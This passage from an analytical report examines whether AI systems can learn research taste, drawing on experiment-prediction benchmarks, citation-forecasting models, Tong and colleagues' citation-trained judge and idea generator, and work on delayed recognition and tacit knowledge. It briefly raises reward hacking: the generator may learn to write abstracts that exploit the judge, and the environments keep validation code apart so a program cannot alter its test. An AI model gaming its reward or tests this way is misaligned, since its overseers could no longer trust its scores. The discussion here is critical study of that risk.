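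An error of 0.02 may be tiny on one task and huge on another, so Jaffe and Sherburn scale each error by how much the scores had been moving. If y is the actual score, ŷ the prediction and d the average size of the change between consecutive earlier scores in that run, then

scaled error = |ŷ − y| / d, with a maximum of 2.

For example, if the earlier scores were 0.50, 0.56 and 0.54, the changes from one score to the next are 0.06 and 0.02, so d is 0.04. If the model predicts 0.57 and the actual score is 0.55, the scaled error is 0.5. The maximum keeps a few very inaccurate predictions from dominating the average.

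Predicting that an experiment will repeat the run's last score gives an average scaled error of 0.608, and predicting the run's best score so far gives 0.561. No forecaster can reach zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. To estimate this noise, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine more times each with new random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score would have a scaled error of about 0.211. The lowest achievable error is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out differences in how the coding agent carries out the same description.

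Models have closed half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, bringing the error to about 0.41. They have closed slightly less than half if the gap is measured from the better of the two simple guesses, 0.561. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn fit an S-shaped curve that starts at the last-score baseline and levels off at the noise floor. On this curve, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that progress follows a different curve or that the floor is wrong.

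The test had no human forecasters, so it can't show whether models predict these results better than experts. But Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline at running TasteVal's experiments while models' predictions were far from the noise floor. A system can evidently choose experiments well even when it can't predict most of their results, perhaps because it responds well to the results it gets.

### From predicting to choosing

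Better prediction can lead to better choices, at least when every experiment has the same goal. Wang and colleagues had a model choose three experiments from each group of 16. On average, the model lost 58% less gain from missing the best candidate when it had records from the same setting. They then let the model choose 24 experiments over several rounds, and starting with records improved the best result by 15.8%. The benefit was smaller, probably in part because a model that starts without records can learn from its own results.

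In this kind of search, the value of an experiment is the improvement in the score. But much research aims to find something out, and an experiment with a foreseeable result may then be worth very little. Suppose a lab can adopt a new training method that gains 10 units if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't. If the chance of success is 90%, adopting it untested is worth 8 units on average. A perfect test would raise that to 9, because the lab would adopt the method only if it worked, so the test is worth 1 unit. If the chance is 50%, adopting the method untested is worth nothing on average, and a perfect test is worth 5 units. A lab that ran only the experiments most likely to succeed would skip this second, more useful test.

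Long shots pose a similar problem. An idea with a 2% chance of success and a value of 100 if it works is worth more on average than one with an 80% chance and a value of 1, but researchers who chose by predicted success would pick the second. They would probably also avoid the jumps to unstudied chemicals that Foster and colleagues counted.

A surprising result isn't always valuable, since it is more likely to be a mistake and may be about something that doesn't matter. But researchers can't tell how surprising a result is unless somebody wrote down a prediction first. Davies has argued for years that evaluators should begin by collecting such predictions from their clients, but can't recall ever getting them to do it (*Predict science to improve science*). AI forecasts would make predictions easy to collect, and an experiment would deserve a second look if a reliable forecaster was confident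 and wrong about it.

All these tests also supply the candidates and the measure of success. The researcher with the Zulu data had neither when she chose her question. A good predictor could have predicted that repetition would hurt the smaller languages, but not whether anyone would care about the answer in two years. Her experiments couldn't settle that either, because it depends on what other researchers do with the result.

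## Learning from citations which research will matter

Researchers usually cite the results they use, so citations record which questions other people cared about. These records exist for millions of papers. A model could learn from them which kinds of work a field takes up, then apply those lessons to ideas nobody has tried yet.

### The argument that taste is learnable

The case for this approach has three premises:

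1. Taste is an estimate of an idea's value, made before anyone knows how the idea will turn out.
2. People learn to make such estimates from feedback, by seeing which of their own and other people's ideas turn out well.
3. A model can learn from far more of this feedback than a person can.

If so, a model with enough training should estimate value at least as well as an experienced researcher.

Nanda defends the second premise. He thinks talent matters but that people learn most of their taste, and he compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out bad and improves with examples. But examples are scarce. An experiment can produce a result within hours, while it may take months to find out whether a project was a good choice, so people develop experimental taste faster than they learn problem selection. Nanda advises students to speed this up by predicting what a mentor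 will say before asking, then studying the cases they got wrong. Training a model to predict citation counts is similar, except that the model learns from the research community's response instead of a mentor's.

For the third premise, Tong and colleagues point out that even experienced researchers know only a few specialised areas. Someone who read a paper a day for forty years would read about 14,600, whereas Tong and colleagues drew their training data from 2.1 million papers.

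Anthropic compares research taste to explaining jokes and suggests that taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. It also considers the possibility that more data and computing power will never produce the judgment of a great researcher, and that a new idea, such as a different architecture, would be necessary. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. But the value of a research problem is unusually hard to measure, so improvement in measurable capabilities is weak evidence that taste will improve too.

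The first premise leaves out part of taste, since somebody has to think of an idea before anyone can estimate its value. The argument also depends on the feedback a model gets being as informative as the feedback a person gets. A mentor can explain why an idea is poor, and people also learn from failed projects, but citation counts come without reasons and exist only for published work.

### Forecasts from early citations

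According to *SciImpact* (2026), early attempts to predict citations used information available at publication or soon after, such as the author's track record. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, instead used the paper's own first years of citations. In their model, a paper's chance of attracting another citation at time t is proportional to

η × c(t) × P(t)

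Here c(t) is the number of citations the paper already has, because well-known papers attract more. P(t) describes aging, and eventually falls as the paper's ideas pass into later work. The fitness, η, covers everything else that makes the community respond to one paper more than another. Solving the model gives the total number of citations by time t:

c(t) = m × (exp[λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)] − 1)

The function Φ rises from 0 to 1 along the cumulative bell curve, m is the average number of references in a new paper (set at 30), and λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers. The parameter μ sets how soon the citations come, and σ how long they continue. In the long run Φ reaches 1, so the paper's lifetime total depends only on λ:

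c(∞) = m × (e^λ − 1)

A paper with a λ of 1 should end up with about 52 citations, and one with a λ of 2 with about 192.

Wang, Song and Barabási checked this with papers from three journals of very different prestige. Among papers with a λ of about 1, those in *Cell* initially had more citations than those in *Physical Review B*, but by year 20 the totals were much closer. Papers that had equal citation counts after two years diverged in their later totals. The researchers then fitted the model to the first five years of citations for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. Twenty-five years later, 93.5% of the papers were within the predicted range.

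Wang, Mei and Hicks disputed how useful these forecasts are in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014). When they repeated the analysis, they got implausibly large parameters and very large errors for 14.75% of papers. They also found that a paper's early citations predicted its later ones better than the model did. The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that overfitting caused the errors, that a standard correction removes them, and that even without the correction the model predicts better than early citations do.

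The forecast needs five years of citations to a finished paper, so it comes too late to help anyone choose a problem. It also fails when recognition comes late. Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks became famous four decades after publication, when network science emerged. Wang, Song and Barabási note that early and late citations are correlated for most papers, but not for the papers that are eventually cited most.

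*Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (Weis and Jacobson, 2021) describes DELPHI, a system that tries to identify impactful research sooner. It uses a network of papers, authors and other publication data from 42 life-science journals, and tracks how the network changes over time. It aims to identify the top 5% of papers by age-adjusted importance in the network, which hold over 35% of the total impact by that measure. According to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts 'seminal' research* (2021), DELPHI learned from almost 1.7 million biotechnology papers which features go with high impact after five years, and it picked out 19 of 20 seminal breakthroughs. That result means little without the number of false alarms, since a system that flagged every paper would have found all 20. DELPHI also needs a published paper,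 because it tracks the early spread of ideas, as MIT News reported.

### Forecasts from networks of concepts

A forecast that helps with problem selection has to be made before the paper is written. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers and linked two concepts whenever they appeared together. A program received the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 and had to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked by 2021.

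Krenn and colleagues scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random pair that did become linked above a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. The best of ten methods reached 93%, and over 99.5% when the task was to predict which pairs would appear together in at least three papers. Methods using hand-designed features, such as how many neighbours two concepts share, beat those that learned from the network without such features.

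These forecasts show that researchers' choices of topic are quite predictable, but a popular topic can be a poor one. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) therefore adds citation data. Its knowledge graph has 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics and draws on 21 million papers. For each unlinked pair of concepts, a neural network takes 141 numbers describing their links and citations and predicts whether papers combining them will receive at least 100 citations within three years. Trained on what happened between 2016 and 2019 and tested on 2019 to 2022, the neural network reached an AUC of 0.948.

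Most of that success comes from predicting which pairs anyone will study at all. The average pair in the test had 0.029 citations, since hardly any of the 10 million ever appeared in a paper. A single measure of how much the two concepts' neighbours overlap gave an AUC of 0.888. Gu and Krenn then kept only pairs that researchers later combined, and tried to predict which would get at least 100 citations and which at most five. The AUC fell to just over 0.67. This second test is the one relevant to taste, and its result is only moderately better than guessing, even though leaving out the pairs with between 6 and 99 citations made the task easier.

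A pair of concepts also needs much more work before it becomes a research problem. The network ranked "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" first among about 694 million pairs that nobody had combined by January 2023. Gu and Krenn call this pair a very high-risk bet. They suggest restricting the search to the interests of particular scientists, who would still have to work out what question, if any, connects the two concepts.

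### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

A language model can read a whole abstract. *MIRAI* (2026) describes a predictor by Hirako and colleagues, built on the older language model BERT. Its citation forecasts for computational linguistics papers had a rank correlation of 0.436 with the real counts. Some predictors, such as *LLM4Impact* (2026), also give the language model a paper's authors, institution, venue and references. These details may improve the forecast, but a famous laboratory's name is weak evidence that an idea is good.

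Tong and colleagues leave out the names, and they also use the predictor to train a second model that proposes ideas. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. The March 2026 version used 696,758 pairs of papers, and a later revision, whose figures appear below, used 720,341.

They first pair papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that the label doesn't simply reflect a paper's age or how busy its field is. They keep a pair if the citation counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations passes, but one with 100 and 80 doesn't, because the gap is only 20%. About 83% of the pairs come from physics.

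They then train a model, Scientific Judge, on these pairs. It reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. Its answer is checked against the citation record and earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and training makes those that score above the average of the eight more likely.

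In one example, the judge compared a new reinforcement learning algorithm with a method for generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm. One of its reasons, which a researcher might well give too, was that such algorithms stay useful while methods for generating data change quickly.

The last step is to train the idea generator, Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. No citation record exists for an imaginary paper, so the judge supplies the reward. The generator proposes a group of G ideas for each starting paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea i is its win rate:

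rᵢ = (number of other ideas it beats) / (G − 1)

With four ideas, there are six comparisons. Suppose they come out as follows.

| Idea | Beats | Loses to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | none | 3/3 = 1 |
| B | C, D | A | 2/3 |
| C | D | A, B | 1/3 |
| D | none | A, B, C | 0/3 = 0 |

The average reward is always one half, so training makes ideas like A and B more likely and ideas like C and D less likely. Comparing ideas avoids scoring a single idea on its own, which is difficult even for people. But the rewards are relative, so if all four ideas are worthless, the best of them still gets a reward of 1.

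### How well the judge and the generator do

As in Wen and colleagues' test, a judge gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Tong and colleagues trained judges of several sizes, and the table gives the results for one with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, same period as the training papers | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
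| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at the machine-learning conference ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The 2025 result matters most because it is the best check against leakage. Some of these papers appeared before the underlying model's release, but training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on the 194 pairs from well after the release.

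The judgment carries over only partly to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the same model on computer science alone, its accuracy on physics rose by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 when the training included physics. Much of what the judge learns therefore seems to be knowledge of a particular field, as it is for people.

The test pairs are easier than many real choices. In the main test, the more-cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The review-score test used only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, after removing the papers on which reviewers disagreed most. The median gap in scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

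Special training also mattered less for large models. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test, about the same as the trained judge, and 87.5% on computer science, where the judge scored 83.5%. Large models may learn much of this skill from ordinary training, although they may also have read about these older papers.

To test the generator, Tong and colleagues had three other language models choose between its ideas and those the same model produced before training. The 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of the time, and the 4-billion-parameter version won 76.5%. For starting papers from later in 2025, the figures were 83.0% and 76.0%. The larger generator won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 but 43.0% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

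Much of this improvement didn't depend on citations. When the judge used during training hadn't itself been trained on citations, the larger generator still beat its original version 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% of the time for the later papers. Since two equally good generators would each win half the time, training the judge on citations accounts for only about a quarter to two-fifths of the gain. The rest may come from the generator learning to write abstracts that language models generally prefer.

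### Why other tests found little skill

*TastyBench*, the test of experiment selection, found frontier models bad at a similar task. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It measured each paper's value by citation velocity, the slope of a straight line through the paper's accumulated citations over its first 15 months. One language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, and another compared the ideas two at a time. The second model's score was the correlation between the ranking from its comparisons and the ranking by citation velocity.

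Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did poorly with each of three prompts, and no better than weaker open models. Summaries of 300 to 400 words describing the technical approach helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, but these sections often discuss the results.

These results differ from Tong and colleagues' partly because all 38 papers were on one topic and had already attracted some attention, which made them much harder to tell apart than pairs in which one paper has twice the other's citations. Also, with only 38 papers, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.15 or more in either direction, so a modest amount of skill could easily have gone unnoticed.

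The models also had different things to read. An abstract shows a paper's framing, the breadth of its claims and how well the method did, while a one-line core idea shows almost none of this. A judge that does well with the abstract and badly with the idea may rely on the framing and the results. The core idea is the fairer test of problem selection because it is close to what a researcher has at the start. But one line may leave out technical details that an expert would need, and TastyBench had no human scores to show whether the task is possible.

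A third study suggests that models lack information about where a field is going. In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to forecast the impact of new papers, and the models couldn't reliably distinguish high-impact papers from ordinary ones. A system that tracks how topics shift over time did considerably better on 3,200 papers from three fast-changing subfields, and giving its signals to the language models improved their forecasts too. A working researcher hears from colleagues that twenty other groups have just started on the same problem, or that the field has moved on. An abstract can't show this, so a model would need a current source for it.

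### From citations to research value

Tong and colleagues present results that support the claim that a model can learn to predict from abstracts which of two similar papers will attract more citations soon after publication. They conclude more broadly that AI can learn scientific taste, but establishing that would take several more steps.

Citations mainly measure attention. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for scientific forecasting, treats them as an imperfect proxy for impact and a measure of early scholarly attention, and Weis and Jacobson call citation-based metrics easily manipulated. Tong and colleagues count the judge's success at predicting Altmetric scores as evidence that its judgment transfers, but the Altmetric score combines mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents, and they acknowledge that it doesn't measure scientific quality. A judge that predicts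 such mentions as well as it predicts citations may have learned what gets noticed. Still, good work often gets noticed, and the judge's success with review scores suggests that it has learned more than popularity.

The judge doesn't seem to rely only on the topic or the authors' reputation. When Tong and colleagues tested it on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, and on pairs about very similar subjects, training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

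The period is also short. Tong and colleagues define impact as citations over a paper's whole life, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers on July 22, 2026, when the oldest were under 19 months old and the newest about seven. Wang, Song and Barabási found that early citations are least informative about the papers that matter most in the end. Because a few papers receive a large share of all citations, a judge could be right about most pairs and still miss much of the total value.

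Matching the papers by subfield makes the comparisons fair, but it also limits what the judge can learn, because no comparison shows whether one subfield is more worthwhile than another. A researcher deciding whether to leave a crowded area for a new one has to weigh one subfield against another.

Another difficulty is that authors write abstracts after they know their results. The judge learns from projects that worked well enough to write up, while a researcher choosing a problem doesn't know whether the project will work. As in Foster and colleagues' break-even calculation, an idea's expected value is its chance of success times its value if it succeeds, and the judge has learned only about its value if it succeeds. Suppose one idea has a 10% chance of working and would get 200 citations, and another has a 60% chance and would get 50. The first would average 20 citations and the second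 30, but a judge given two confident abstracts would rank the first higher. A predictor like the one Wen and colleagues trained could help estimate the chance of success, so the two kinds of model might work better together than alone. Tong and colleagues list the feasibility of experiments among the parts of taste they haven't covered.

This affects the generator more than the judge. The generator writes abstracts for work that nobody has done, and it is rewarded when that work sounds important, whether or not the method would succeed. The three models that scored the ideas were asked the same question as the judge, which paper would have more citations, so an abstract that exploits the judge could score well with them too. Tong and colleagues defend this panel by noting that its majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs in their citation benchmark, but those pairs were real papers with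 real results.

No human researchers took part in either comparison, so the results can't show whether the judge or the generator has better taste than an expert. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally, and suggest testing some. That would soon show which ideas work, but it would take years to find out which ones had impact as they define it.

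## Why feedback on research value is scarce, late and incomplete

People and models both learn research taste from how earlier choices turned out. But a researcher chooses few problems in a career, and it can take decades to find out whether a choice was good. The outcome also depends on much besides the choice, and nobody sees the outcome of a problem that everyone rejected. Training on citations eases the shortage by using the choices of a whole field, but the feedback is still late, incomplete and affected by other factors.

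### Too few verdicts

Suppose a researcher picks the better of two projects 60% of the time. Telling her apart from someone who tosses a coin takes a surprisingly large number of verdicts. With the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting her skill, the number is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 190

If she were right 70% of the time, she would need 47 verdicts, but at 55% she would need about 780. Someone who finishes three projects a year for forty years gets 120 verdicts, and those aren't independent, because projects in the same line of work tend to succeed or fail together.

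A career is therefore usually too short to show whether a researcher has moderately good taste. Researchers can still learn from their work, since they can often see why a project failed.

AI developers can get more feedback on research ideas by making research tasks short. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a research environment with two functions. One gives the model a working codebase. The other takes an idea the model has written, implements it in a copy of the code, runs the experiment and returns the benchmark score. The validation code is in a separate file that the implementing program can't change, so the program can't raise the score by altering the test.

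*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes environments like this for two real problems, language model pretraining and post-training. Reinforcement learning on the scores improved the model's average idea but not its best ones, because the model converged on simple ideas. That is a poor result for research, where the best ideas matter most. Evolutionary search, which builds on the ideas that have scored well so far, often produced meaningful ideas but tended to stop improving early.

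Good tasks are also scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn created all eight of TasteVal's tasks from scratch to keep them out of the models' training data. Each task's goal is fixed in advance, so more tasks like these would mainly train experimental taste.

### Verdicts that arrive decades late

Reinforcement learning has long had methods, such as extra rewards for exploring, for cases where a reward comes many steps after the action that earned it. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes this kind of delay from slow verification, which limits how much training data can exist. For example, a laboratory with 50 benches and two-week experiments gets at most 1,300 results a year, however good its learning algorithm is.

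Recognition by other scientists can take much longer than two weeks. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the delay for 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences. A sleeping beauty is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then suddenly many citations. Earlier studies had used arbitrary cutoffs for how long a paper must sleep and how many citations it must then get. Ke and colleagues instead draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and add up how far the paper falls short of the line:

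B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations grow steadily has a B of 0. If nobody cites a paper for 40 years and it then peaks at 40 citations a year, B is 780. If it reaches the same peak after ten uncited years, B is 180.

B varies continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties. Many sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson drew little attention for over a century. Work by well-known scientists can also be overlooked, as happened to the famous paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned quantum mechanics. Chance doesn't explain these delays. When Ke and colleagues reshuffled the citations among physics papers while preserving their time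 order, the largest B was 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 has a B of 1,722.

Extreme delays in recognition are rare, however. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* cites an estimate by Glänzel and Garfield that only 1.3 papers in 10,000 are neglected at first and highly cited later. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, the longer a paper goes with almost no citations, the more rapidly its chance of later recognition falls. A judge that learned from early citations would therefore be right about most neglected papers, though its few mistakes could be serious.

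Some of the early verdicts may not have been mistakes. The top sleeping beauties became important in disciplines other than the ones in which they were published, and a result may be of little use until another field has developed enough to use it. In that case, even a researcher with excellent taste would have ranked the paper low at the time.

### One result, many decisions

Even when feedback arrives, luck has usually affected it. With the variances that Sinatra and colleagues fitted for physicists, a paper by a physicist one standard deviation above the median in Q, the personal factor, gets more citations than a paper by a median physicist only about 63% of the time.

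A single experiment can also mislead. A disappointing result may mean the idea is bad, but *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) lists other possible causes, including a misread specification, a coding error, a data-processing fault and infrastructure problems. In the Zulu project, a bug in the script that repeats small collections could have looked just like harm from repetition.

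The final result of a project also doesn't show which of its dozens of decisions helped. The most useful experiment may have been one that failed, because it ruled out a wrong hypothesis. An early improvement may have led to a dead end.

In the Meta study *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by separating decisions from execution. In their system, MIRA, one model reads a summary of the work so far and either writes instructions for the next investigation or stops the project. A separate agent carries out the instructions. Training changes only the deciding model, so it doesn't spread credit over thousands of lines of code and tool output.

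MIRA can learn from the final outcome or from intermediate signals. The intermediate reward is the improvement in the best score so far. If a project starts at 0.40 and its next three scores are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70, the rewards are 0.15, 0 and 0.15. The second investigation gets nothing by this measure, even if it made the third one possible. MIRA therefore also learns to forecast how much improvement is still to come. If V is the forecast before a decision, V′ the forecast after it and r the immediate reward, the basic unit of credit is

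r + V′ − V

Suppose the forecast was 0.05 before the second investigation and 0.12 after it. The decision then gets 0.07 in credit, even though the score went down. Samanta and colleagues combine this amount with the corresponding amounts from later decisions, so that a decision can also get credit for benefits the forecast missed.

They tested the method with a 27-billion-parameter model on four kinds of task. Three have 100 tasks each: finding formulas that fit data, discovering physical laws and working out causal networks. The fourth is small-scale research on neural network architectures, where the table gives the number of wins over the untrained system in 100 paired runs. The agents could not see the final evaluation while they worked.

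| Training signal | Formulas solved | Physical laws solved | Architecture wins | Causal networks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50 | 8 | n/a | 76 |
| Final success or failure | 65 | 6 | 49 | 56 |
| Intermediate improvements | 60 | 10 | 58 | 48 |

Training on intermediate signals did better than training on final outcomes on two kinds of task and worse on the other two. On causal networks, both kinds of training seriously harmed performance. Two other versions of the method, which used a separate model for the forecasts, avoided most or all of the harm, but they too did worse on causal networks with intermediate signals than with final outcomes. The differences on physical laws amount to only a few tasks, and 58 wins in 100 could easily be luck. These results suggest that a model can learn something about directing research from a few hundred projects or fewer, but they don't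 show that intermediate signals are generally a good substitute for final outcomes.

### Projects nobody tried

A lab finds out how its approved projects went, but not how the rejected ones would have gone. The predictor described earlier approves 26 of 100 ideas, and 8 of those succeed. The other 74 might include 2 good ideas or 30. The lab's records would be identical in both cases, so a judge who rejects most of the good ideas can look as skilled as one who misses few. A model trained on these records would have no outcomes to learn from for the kinds of ideas the predictor always rejected.

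Occasionally, rejected work survives and shows what the judge missed. In late 1969, a Canadian defence laboratory submitted the first article on a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, to a journal, which rejected it because the referee found it not particularly interesting. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that laboratories around the world were soon trying to build one, and that new papers citing the original work appeared at a rate of about thirteen a quarter.

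Failures are missing from the published literature too. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working TEA laser. The copy didn't work, nobody could explain why, and the group gave up. A model trained on the published literature would learn about the successful lasers but not how often sensible attempts fail.

AI agents make the alternatives easier to see because they can attempt the same task many times and keep complete logs. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for attempts that start alike and then diverge, with one succeeding and the other failing. They also use single runs in which an agent abandons one approach and recovers with another. They hide everything after the point of decision and ask a model which of the two directions was better.

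Pan and colleagues started with 2,677 software-engineering runs and 1,132 AI research runs. A model proposed 4,657 decision points, of which 502 passed a series of checks. Two people who could see the outcomes reviewed 100 of these. When they had a clear preference, they agreed with the label 98.8% of the time. But the checks had kept only cases where the answer was clear in hindsight, so real decisions are often less clear.

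A model again had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when the early part of the log already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0%, about the same as guessing, when the evidence appeared only after substantial further work. Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest changed two models' scores by only −0.2 and +2.2 percentage points.

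The logs can also be used to train models. Pan and colleagues gave a model the correct direction and had it write out reasoning that led there. They then trained the same model to produce this reasoning without seeing the answer. Its accuracy on decisions from unfamiliar software tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When the trained model advised an agent on 41 such tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% when all the advice was correct.

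That improvement probably overstates the value of the trained judgment. The advice covered decisions found in earlier runs on the same 41 tasks, and one of the two options at each decision was already known to have worked. Pan and colleagues didn't test advice that picked between the two at random, so it isn't clear how much the agent gained just from hearing about the options. All the training questions came from software engineering.

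Parallel attempts still reveal nothing about a direction that none of them took. In the research part of the benchmark, each pair of attempts came from the same model, which may miss the same good ideas every time. A lab could check for this by running a random sample of the ideas it rejects. If 30 of the 74 rejected ideas were good, a random sample of ten would include about four of them. If only 2 were good, the sample would probably include neither. Agents make this check practical for short experiments, but not for a five-year research program.

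### Knowledge that never reaches the page

Even a complete library of papers would leave out part of what researchers know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced researcher may sense that an experiment is a waste of time without being able to explain why, just as people can recognize a face but can't say how they do it.

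The TEA laser is a good test of how much this matters, because it either works or it doesn't. Collins interviewed members of five North American laboratories and seven British ones that had built or were building the laser. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, although much had been published and several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by hiring people from it.

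The missing details could look trivial. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, making its inductance too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

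Often the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others a set of equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes, and the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group found the machining impossibly difficult. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An interviewer recording the original experts' knowledge would have written down a false requirement.

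Scientists left out other details on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove its authors have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing the visitors wouldn't think to ask about the important points.

Missing knowledge also makes failures harder to interpret. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat them, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. In the meantime, nobody could be sure whether the Russians were wrong or the Western laboratories lacked the skill. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) says the discrepancy caused mistrust. It also calls the significance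 of tacit knowledge moot, and a slow replication can have other causes.

Building a laser is execution, so these cases are only indirect evidence about taste. But knowing which of many details could matter is very close to experimental taste, since it determines what to test when something fails. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be knowing which improvements tend to disappear in larger models. The code and results of an abandoned experiment may survive, but researchers often don't write down why they abandoned it. If the researcher with the Zulu data drops her question after three runs, no paper will mention it.

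Better records could recover some of this. The models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested made much better predictions when they had records of earlier experiments. Agents can record their failures and their stated reasons as they work, and MIRA's agents finish each investigation with a note on the evidence and the open questions. But such logs contain the agents' judgment, which may be worse than that of the best human researchers. To capture human judgment, a lab could record its researchers at work or interview them, and one test of AI systems already uses real research sessions. Recordings would show choices that the researchers can't explain, including what they looked at first and when they gave up. Interviews would capture less, as the banister rail example suggests.

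### A stock that loses value

Reading everything would also go out of date. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut treats taste as a stock, like a company's machinery. It grows as a person or team observes experiments, either directly or through textbooks and colleagues. It shrinks because people forget, and because lessons from old experiments apply less well as the frontier of research moves. A simple way to write this is

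next year's stock = (1 − d) × S + e × x

where S is the current stock, x is the number of experiments observed in a year, e is how much taste each one adds, and d is the share of the stock that loses its value each year.

On this model, a system that absorbs every textbook, paper and interview gets a one-time boost. After five years, 77% of the boost is left if d is 5%, but only 17% if d is 30%. Sourbut thinks the boost has limited value but says it isn't clear how limited. Finding out requires knowing d, which is probably much higher in machine learning than in a slow-moving field.

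Faster experiments don't necessarily solve the problem, because they also move the frontier. Suppose the share lost each year is proportional to the number of experiments the whole field runs, so that d = k × N. The stock then stops changing when gains equal losses, at

S = (e / k) × (x / N)

Doubling the speed of all research doubles both x and N and leaves the stock of taste unchanged. A learner can end up with more taste only by learning more from each experiment, observing a larger share of the field's experiments, or learning lessons that stay useful for longer. This fits Sourbut's view that better taste depends mainly on how efficiently a researcher learns from experiments. It also suggests an advantage for AI systems, since copies of a model can share everything they observe.

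More general lessons stay useful for longer. Sourbut thinks that broad habits such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty carry over between fields, but that people learn mostly from their own field which experiments are informative. If enough of taste is general, a model could learn it in fields with fast feedback and use it in fields with slow feedback.

MIRA offers some evidence of this kind of transfer. Samanta and colleagues found that forecasts trained on three kinds of task were more accurate on the fourth than untrained forecasts, even before the model had seen any examples of it. After five example projects, the typical error was still lower by 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a single decision-maker on everything except causal networks, and it solved 84 of the 100 causal tasks, up from 76 without training. However, its forecasts had already been trained on causal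 networks, so the task wasn't entirely new to it. More importantly, a program can score all four kinds of task automatically, so the experiment shows transfer between fields with fast feedback, which is easier than transfer to a field where feedback takes twenty years.

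## Judging the quality of proposals and papers

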